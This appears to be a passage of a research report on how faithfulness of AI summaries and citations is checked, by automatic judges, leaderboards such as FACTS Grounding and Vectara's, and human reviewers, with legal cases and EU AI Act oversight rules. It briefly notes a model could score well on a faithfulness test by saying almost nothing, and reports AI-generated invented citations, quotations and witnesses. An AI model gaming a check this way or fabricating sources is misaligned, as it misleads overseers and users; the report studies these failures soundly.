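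They repeated this with many questions and counted only the cases in which the model gave the same phrase again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when they had picked that document at random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

A model can therefore cite a document just because it contains a matching phrase. The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but that figure comes from testing one model on documents with planted text. It does not show how many ordinary citations have this problem.

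When someone wants to confirm a fact, whether the source supports the claim matters more than whether the model relied on it. A page that names Berlin as Germany's capital is good evidence even if the model never used it. Reliance matters when the source changes. If a shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, a model that relies on the policy will give the new figure, while one that answers from memory may give the old figure and cite the new policy.

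### How a claim check works

The standard automatic check has three steps. First, a language model splits the answer into atomic claims. Then a search step finds the passage in the source most relevant to each claim, unless the source is short enough to use whole. Finally, a judge model decides whether that text supports the claim.

Here is how the check should work on three claims from the velarin summaries.

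| Claim | Passage found | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness | "Three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness." | Supported |
| The patients were aged 18 to 65 | "Researchers at one hospital gave 48 adults with chronic migraine either velarin or a placebo for 12 weeks." | Not supported |
| The trial proved that velarin works | "The researchers called the result preliminary." | Not supported |

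Each step can fail. If the first model shortens the last claim to "The trial tested velarin", the overstatement is lost before the claim reaches the judge. If the search returns the sentence about two fewer headache days instead of the one with the word "preliminary", the judge may accept "proved". The judge may also accept the age range based on the general fact that many trials recruit adults under 65.

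Some checkers skip the first two steps and judge the whole answer at once. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four collections of summaries that people had marked for errors. It scored each checker by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries the checker flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

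GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked claims separately and 77.4% when it checked whole summaries with the best prompt. The second figure was the highest average of any existing method tested. HHEM, a much smaller model built only for this task, did slightly better when it checked claims separately (67.1%) than when it checked whole summaries (65.8%).

Splitting a summary into claims can make a checker worse because false alarms add up. If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and a summary fails whenever one claim does, a faithful summary with ten claims has about a 26% chance of failing. But splitting also shows a reviewer which claim to look at, unlike a verdict on the whole summary.

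### How often is the judge right?

Tamber and colleagues improved the judge with a method called FaithJudge, which gives it, as examples, other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries of 75 articles, chosen because earlier detectors had often disagreed about them. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with the examples, compared with 68.8% at best without them.

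The table shows its verdicts on the summaries that people had marked as either clearly faulty or faithful.

| Human label | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Faithful | 27 | 176 | 203 |

The judge flagged 322 of the 396 faulty summaries, a sensitivity of 81%. Of the 349 summaries it flagged, 322 were faulty, a precision of 92%. It also flagged 13% of the faithful summaries.

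The precision is high partly because two-thirds of these summaries were faulty. The next table applies the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate to 10,000 summaries from assistants that make fewer errors.

| Faulty summaries | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,066 | 934 | 665 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 1,626 | 374 | 1,064 | 60% |
| 500 | 407 | 93 | 1,264 | 24% |

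If 5% of an assistant's summaries are faulty, three out of four alarms are false, even though the judge is as good as before. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the alarms. The real rates would differ, since FaithBench consists of unusually hard cases.

These figures exclude 84 summaries with details that are true but not in the article. The judge passed 50 of them. Passing them is a failure if the task is to stay faithful to the source, but many users would not object to the added details.

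FaithJudge also needs other summaries of the same document that people have already marked. This works for a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, but nobody has marked summaries of a contract that a user has just uploaded.

Judges do better when the facts are clear. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, human reviewers agreed with almost all the verdicts on single claims. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, then tested whether other models could spot the errors he had identified. Leading models scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, which combines sensitivity and precision. A wrong employer or birthplace is easier to detect than a slightly exaggerated conclusion, so a judge's score on biographies is weak evidence of how well it would check a medical summary.

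### FACTS Grounding

Two public leaderboards use automatic judges to compare how faithfully models answer from documents. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples and kept 859 of them private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request written by a person, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The requests are for summaries, rewritten text or answers to questions in fields such as finance, medicine and law.

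*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same examples but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge reads the whole response and fails it if even one informative claim lacks support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

A model could do well on such a test by saying very little. In one example, a document explains why a company's revenue fell, and the user asks for the main reasons. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the document but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and they count it as a failure if it doesn't.

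Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they published imply these counts.

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

Gemini agreed with people on 76% of the responses and GPT-5 on 72%. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 79%, because most responses were supported, but it would have caught no errors. Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini and GPT-5 because, of the models they tried, these had the best balance between performance on supported responses and performance on unsupported ones.

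At these error rates, the judges would give a model that never made an unsupported claim a score of only about 78%. The rates may differ from one model to another, but a score of 74% does not mean that 26% of the responses contained errors.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. OpenAI's older o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. None of these are among the leading models of late 2026.

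### Vectara's leaderboard

The other leaderboard comes from Vectara, which sells tools to detect and correct hallucinations and employs several of the researchers behind FaithJudge. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models hallucinate, although badly ranking the models its customers choose between would not help it either.

Vectara asks each model to summarise articles concisely, using only what each article contains. HHEM then scores every summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, but the leaderboard also lists the share that each model did summarise.

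Vectara's original *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. By August 2025, the best models' hallucination rates were so close to zero that the leaderboard could barely separate them. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini had a rate of 0.8%. Later that year, Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them complex. One is a technical manual explaining how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how it starts up.

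The rates rose sharply. When the new board launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and several leading models exceeded 10%.

Length probably accounts for part of the rise. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the original, or about 40 words for a 200-word article and 1,000 words for a 5,000-word one. As with AI Overviews, a longer summary has more claims that can be wrong, even if the model is just as accurate on each one. Long articles also contain more names and numbers for the model to confuse.

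Vectara's results fit this explanation, because rates on the new leaderboard were higher for longer articles and for complex ones. But the company also changed the prompt and switched from an open version of HHEM to its commercial one, so the increase may be only partly due to the documents.

A different checker can change a model's rate just as much. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives o3-mini a hallucination rate of 12.5%, about 16 times its rate on Vectara's old board. The FaithJudge test includes difficult articles from that board, as well as tasks other than summarising. FaithJudge's ranking was closer to the human one. Among the ten models in FaithBench, Vectara's old board ordered 16 of the 45 pairs differently from the human markers, and FaithJudge six.

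### Why a model can do well on one board and poorly on the other

These are some results from late 2025. A high score is good on FACTS Grounding, and a low one is good on Vectara's board.

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Vectara's new board |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | Over 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro came fourth of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, but it was not among the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. The two tests reward different kinds of answers. FACTS Grounding requires long, useful answers and fails those that avoid the question. Vectara asks for short summaries and counts only unsupported content, so a model that stays close to the source's wording will do well. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid all hallucinations by copying the article.

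Developers choosing a model should therefore look at the board whose task is closer to their own. Neither board measures how often models drop important qualifications. For example, a summary of the velarin trial that left out who benefited would contain no unsupported claim and would still address the request.

### Asking the same question again

Software can also put the same question to the model several times and look for conflicting answers. This check doesn't require a judge that is better than the model. If the source doesn't give the patients' ages, a guessed answer may be "18 to 65" one time and "20 to 60" the next.

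Comparing repeated answers fails to catch an error when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one otherwise. Five answers will include at least one disagreement about 83% of the time. If the model is wrong 98% of the time, they will include one only about 10% of the time. This check may therefore become less useful as models become more consistent, as GPT-6.2 Astra already was in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

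The best-known version is SelfCheckGPT. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists it in *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* with a precision of 84.3% but a sensitivity of only 14.3%, so it missed about six out of seven faulty answers. The best method on that page, RT4CHART, had about the same precision and found 71.8% of the faulty answers.

Repeating the request can reveal any of the three errors if the error appears in only some of the answers. One summary might include the condition about other preventive medicines while another omits it. But a disagreement does not show which answer is right, and two faithful summaries can also differ because they include different facts.

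### Following the model's attention

ClinTrace, the system described in *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses data that a model already produces as it writes. For each new token, it averages the attention to the source across all the model's layers and heads, then finds the source sentence that received the most. It scores each summary sentence by how strongly its tokens' attention is concentrated on particular parts of the source. Sentences whose attention is spread thinly score low, and the system flags them for a clinician.

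In one example, a model summarised a conversation between a doctor and a patient and wrote that the doctor had stressed the need to investigate further. The doctor had not said this, and the sentence received the lowest score of any in the summary.

The researchers tested two small models on patient conversations and chest X-ray reports. The attention check had an AUC of 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model trained on medical data, and 0.59 for Qwen3 8B, a general model, where guessing gives 0.5. A simpler check, which compared the meaning of each summary sentence with the source, did as well for the medical model and better for the general one, with an AUC of 0.70. However, the attention check doesn't require a second model.

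Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the faithful share from 61.7% of all sentences to 72.6% of those kept. We calculate from these figures that about 82% of the withheld sentences were unfaithful, so a clinician who checked them would usually find an error. But only about 43% of all the unfaithful sentences were withheld, and more than a quarter of the sentences kept were still unfaithful.

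Claude Opus 4.6 labeled which sentences were faithful, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand, so any mistakes in its labels affect the results. Many commercial services also don't give customers access to a model's attention data.

ClinTrace is best suited to catching invented facts with no obvious basis in the source. It is likely to miss many overstatements, because a model can focus on the right sentence and still turn "preliminary" into "proved". When a qualification is left out, there is no text for ClinTrace to score.

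Using the models' attention to trace where a sentence came from worked much better than asking the models. When Yan and colleagues asked them to name the source sentences behind their summaries, the answers were only slightly better than random choices. If a user asks a small model where it got a claim, the answer is therefore not very reliable.

### Asking for exact quotations first

A developer can also make the assistant first copy the relevant passages and then answer only from them. Ordinary software can search the source for each quotation and reject any that don't match exactly. This check doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and it would have caught the quotations Perplexity invented about the Birmingham strike.

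An exact quotation can still mislead. For example, a source says that "Patients on velarin averaged two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo", but its next sentence limits the benefit to patients taking no other preventive medicine. An assistant that quotes only the first sentence will pass the check and then give a wrong answer to a patient who already takes another preventive medicine. Whitecross and Rahimi's training method has the same weakness.

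Quotations make overstatements easier for a person to spot. If the assistant writes that the drug "works" and the quotation beside it contains the word "preliminary", a reader can compare the two without opening the document. The software will not detect the difference unless a judge also checks the answer against the quotation. It will also miss an invented fact that the assistant adds to the answer after quoting correctly.

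### Starting from the source

A check for missing qualifications has to list the conditions, exceptions and doubts in the source, look for each one in the answer, and decide whether any missing ones matter to the reader. For velarin, the list would include that the result was preliminary and that only some patients benefited. It might leave out that the trial took place at one hospital.

Judge models can do the middle step moderately well. For a separate FACTS test with questions about images, people listed the essential facts a good answer should contain. For example, if the question is what a locomotive is and when it was introduced, an answer with the wrong year covers only one of the two essential facts. Cheng and colleagues' judge flagged 83% of the answers that people had marked as covering too few of these facts, but about a third of its flags were wrong.

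That test depends on people writing a list for every question. A hospital could write a similar list for its discharge summaries, where the same items matter each time, such as allergies and changes to medicines. A user who uploads a single research paper has no such list. Another model could draft one, but if that list omits the condition about preventive medicines, the check will pass a summary that also omits it.

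## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Many organisations have a person check an assistant's work before anyone acts on it. A reviewer's accuracy can be measured by the share of errors they catch and the share of correct statements they wrongly reject. To measure the first, researchers plant known errors in AI output and count how many of them reviewers notice.

Researchers often attribute missed errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error this bias can cause. People make a commission error when they follow bad advice despite having evidence against it, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A doctor who signs a summary containing an invented allergy makes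 a commission error. A doctor who never asks about a real allergy because the summary left it out makes an omission error.

### How many planted errors do experts catch?

Some of the lowest catch rates come from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

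| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively a catch rate. The most experienced readers' rate was more than twice that of the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. A mammogram reading is also harder to check than a summary, because the reader can't look up the answer in a source. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. The same review describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

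Reviewers also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They detected 29% of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. If the same holds for text, reviewers will often miss small overstatements, such as "reduces" where the source says "may reduce".

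After seeing the AI's ratings, the experts revised only 21% of their own where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it, but an expert whose own rating was already correct had no reason to change it.

Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. The other four studies, which found no bias, all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate automation bias in professional reviewers.

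A trial with real patients also gives some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors who had help were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the trial doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught, because a note can look the same whether the doctor checked the assessment or ignored it.

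### Effort, attitude and time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to be the report's source, calls the effect of effort only a "weak tendency".

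The effect of attitude toward AI is more useful to anyone choosing reviewers. People who disliked AI changed more labels, including some correct ones, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. If nearly all the labels had been correct, changing more of them could have introduced more errors than it fixed.

Checking a summary properly means reading the source too, which takes back some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves (described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots at other hospitals, doctors used few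 of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The frequent edits show that these doctors were reading the drafts they used, but not how many errors they missed.

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* states that reviewers perform worse under the pressure of real work, but does not measure the effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how many lookups a reviewer could make, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without lookups, the model caught none of the defective drafts; it caught 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may do better or worse at each level, but a reviewer who has time to check only a third of the statements needs luck to pick the ones that are wrong.

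### Approving a summary that is mostly right

Even a reviewer who reads everything may approve a summary that contains an error when asked for a single verdict on the whole summary. Researchers normally count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule when they label summaries.

Five language models judged each sentence separately in four collections of summaries that already had human labels. The sentence verdicts were then combined in two ways. The strict rule gives a summary 0 if any sentence is wrong, while an average gives 0.67 to a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence. Labels from people who applied the strict rule should follow the strict score more closely than the average.

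In two of the collections, the human labels followed the average more closely than the strict score, whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models. The researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were too low for false alarms to explain this pattern, even though one false alarm is enough to reduce the strict score to 0.

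Depending on the collection, all five models had found fault with at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled "faithful". A manual check of a sample confirmed faults in 61 of the 78 sentences that all five models had flagged.

The clearest statistical result comes from the HaluEval collection, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers than it looks. The collection's faithful examples appear to be reference summaries supplied with news articles, so reviewers may never have approved them. The four collections also used different labelling procedures, and some annotators may not have been trying to apply a strict rule.

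Asking for a verdict on every sentence should still help, because a bad sentence then gets its own verdict even if the other nine are good. It won't solve the whole problem, since the researchers found the same pattern within sentences, where people accepted some that contained an unsupported detail. It also doesn't help reviewers catch a missing qualification, because there is no sentence to mark. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. When Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that every system missed were all deletions.

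### When the reviewer saw the event

Some reviewers have no document to check against. A doctor approving an ambient scribe's note, a manager approving the minutes of a meeting and a police officer approving a report drafted from body-camera audio may compare the draft with what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how a wrong summary affects that memory.

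They first measured how good such summaries are, using two animated clips, each about 25 seconds long, in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign (the American "give way"). ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words.

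SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that all 20 video summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes each. Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and one stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. The test used only two clips, two models and one prompt, so these figures don't give a general error rate for video summaries, but the instructions were clear and the collision was the main event.

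In the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it, which the researchers had edited to describe either the correct sign or the wrong one, and answered 12 two-choice questions. After the attention checks, 328 people remained in the analysis.

Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%, so the false detail did more than make people unsure. They still remembered some of the clip, since 96.6% correctly answered whether it took place by day or at night.

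The 39-percentage-point gap probably overstates the harm, because an accurate summary also reminds people of the right answer. A warning about who had written the summary did not help. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the effect was the same whether participants believed the author was an AI or a person, and that it did not depend on how much they trusted AI or how familiar they were with it.

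The researchers chose which error to test, and it was not the one the models made most often. Someone who watched the crash might well notice that a summary leaves out the collision, even if they would accept the wrong road sign. The participants also read the summary and answered questions about the clip, which is different from correcting a draft.

SmarterArticles describes a series of 1978 experiments on this effect, also with stop and yield signs, in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of an accident and then gave them false information about it. The false information had a greater effect when people received it just before the memory test than right after the slides. Reviewers are in a similar position, because they read the draft immediately before deciding whether it is right.

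A reviewer who witnessed the event catches errors by noticing where the draft differs from their memory. If reading the draft changes that memory, the reviewer can approve a false statement in good faith, and the approval then looks like independent confirmation. Suppose a police officer signs a report that names the wrong sign and later gives the same account in court. The court has the report and the testimony as two pieces of evidence, but both may come from one AI summary.

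### Looking for errors and going back to the recording

Review worked better in a similar experiment that gave people a way to check. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

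The researchers tested two safeguards: asking people to look actively for errors in the report, and showing them the body-camera footage. The journal article calls both "largely effective". The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes them more cautiously as giving "partial protection".

An instruction to find errors therefore seems to help reviewers more than a label saying that an AI wrote the text, although the two studies used different materials. The footage also helps because reviewers can check the draft against it instead of against their memory, which the draft can alter. A doctor without a recording could get some of this benefit by writing down the medicines and doses before opening the scribe's draft, though neither experiment tested this.

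Feeling sure of one's memory may offer little protection against an assistant's errors. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed people a short video of a robbery and had them write statements with either ordinary GPT or a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. Among those using the ordinary version, people who believed they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote (Studio for Narrative Spaces' *GenAI Shapes Eyewitness Recall*). Discussing an event with a chatbot may also distort people's memory of it. In earlier experiments at the MIT Media Lab, chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation produced more false memories than written misinformation did.

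### Which does the reader see first?

A reviewer who does have the source can read it before or after the summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this order with 278 people, who judged four Amazon products as if buying them for a friend. After reading the product description, half saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, and the others saw the reviews first. The researchers had written a positive and a negative version of each summary, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

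Participants rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage. According to the researchers' model of these ratings, an AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, but the summaries sometimes influenced their judgement more. People may therefore misjudge how much a summary has swayed them. However, when a summary conflicted with the reviews, participants moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary, so reading the source could still correct a first impression.

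This study dealt with opinions about things like a camera or a dog lead, which differ from errors in a contract, and it did not ask anyone to find mistakes. It does suggest that a reviewer should read the source first. Most AI products encourage people to start with the answer by putting it above the links. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it, which agrees with what Germain said about search users. Neither observation shows how often professional reviewers open citations, but a reviewer who doesn't open one can catch only the errors that conflict with what they already know or that make the answer contradict itself.

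### Do fewer errors mean less checking?

The number of errors that reach users depends on both the assistant and the reviewer:

> errors sent out = number of summaries × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 summaries, 50 of them have a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Then 20 bad summaries go out. If a new version of the assistant halves the number of bad summaries to 25 and reviewers still catch 60%, only 10 go out. But if reviewers relax because they so rarely find an error, and their catch rate falls to 20%, 20 bad summaries still go out.

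How far the catch rate has to fall to cancel the improvement depends on how good the reviewers were to begin with.

| Original catch rate | Sent out with 50 errors | Catch rate that sends out as many with 25 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 60% |
| 60% | 20 | 20% |
| 40% | 30 | None (at most 25 can go out) |

A decline in checking matters most when reviewers are careful. If a team catches 80% of errors, a modest drop in that rate is enough to cancel the benefit of a much better assistant. But a team that caught only 40% would send out fewer errors than before with the better assistant, even if it stopped checking altogether.

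Planners often have to assume what share of errors reviewers will catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together, the AI and staff would correct 64% of the detectable errors. If staff corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, the share would fall to 48%.

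Reviewers may have a sensible reason to check less when errors are rarer. In *Counting the Bandages*, checking a whole draft takes nine lookups of three minutes each, or 27 minutes, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours. At an error rate of 5%, checking a draft saves an average of 30 minutes, slightly more than the time it takes. At 2.5% it saves only 15 minutes, so full checking takes longer than the time it saves. This reasoning works if the person who does the checking also loses the time when an error escapes, but in a hospital the patient suffers from the error.

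The AI reviewer in that study checked less when it believed errors were rare. The true error rate was 30%, but when the researchers told it the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. This is good evidence, but only about one model given false information, and the tenfold difference between the true and stated rates was much larger than the halving in the example.

The evidence on people doesn't establish a fall from 60% to 20%. Dratsch's radiologists did badly after ten correct suggestions in a row, but they all had the same start, so the study can't show whether a less reliable start would have made them more careful. *Bias in the Loop* tested the reverse case, with three errors at the start. People became slightly more likely to change correct labels, but the effect was so small that it may have been due to chance. A short experiment like this may also miss a decline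 over months of reviewing drafts that are nearly always correct.

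## What should human review be required to do?

When reviewers miss an error, the organisation or professional that used the assistant has usually been held responsible. Many rules now call for human oversight to prevent such errors, but few require anyone to compare an answer with its source.

### Who answers for an error?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

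In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages over a wrong answer from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal held the airline liable even though the chatbot had linked to the right page, because the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot, and customers had no reason to think one part of it more reliable than another.

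Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology. However, Business Law Today points out that this was a small-claims ruling, not a court decision.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on an IT system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments. The report cited three academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or about 22%, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence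 from a Senate hearing. The government department kept the report's recommendations unchanged.

In a letter published in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte explains that its staff gave AI tools the complete source list and draft citations, and asked for finished citations in a standard style. They also had a tool shorten an existing summary of a court case. Deloitte had trained the team to check AI output against source materials, and the letter says their review corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) said instead that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". An email from Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, shows that the errors came to light after a welfare academic contacted a journalist.

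Courts have dealt with many more cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented precedents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases in late November. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

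The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some cases reach the database late. The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 1,390 cases logged for 2026 from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then.

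Many of the people in the database received only a warning, but some sanctions are severe. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer over an error-filled submission (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

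Stephen Aarons, an American lawyer appealing against a client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT the right source, a trial transcript, and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

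### What existing rules demand

A rule on human review can require a person to be present, be competent, have the authority to reject the output, or check the output against something.

The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Euronews (2025) lists software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications as examples. An airline's fare chatbot or a consultant's summarising tool would not normally count as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

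These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

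Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to verify a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, an overseer could have all the required knowledge and powers without ever comparing an output with its source.

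In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance, but the employer decides whether a reviewer gets two minutes or 20. The Act does place some duties on employers and other users, who must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

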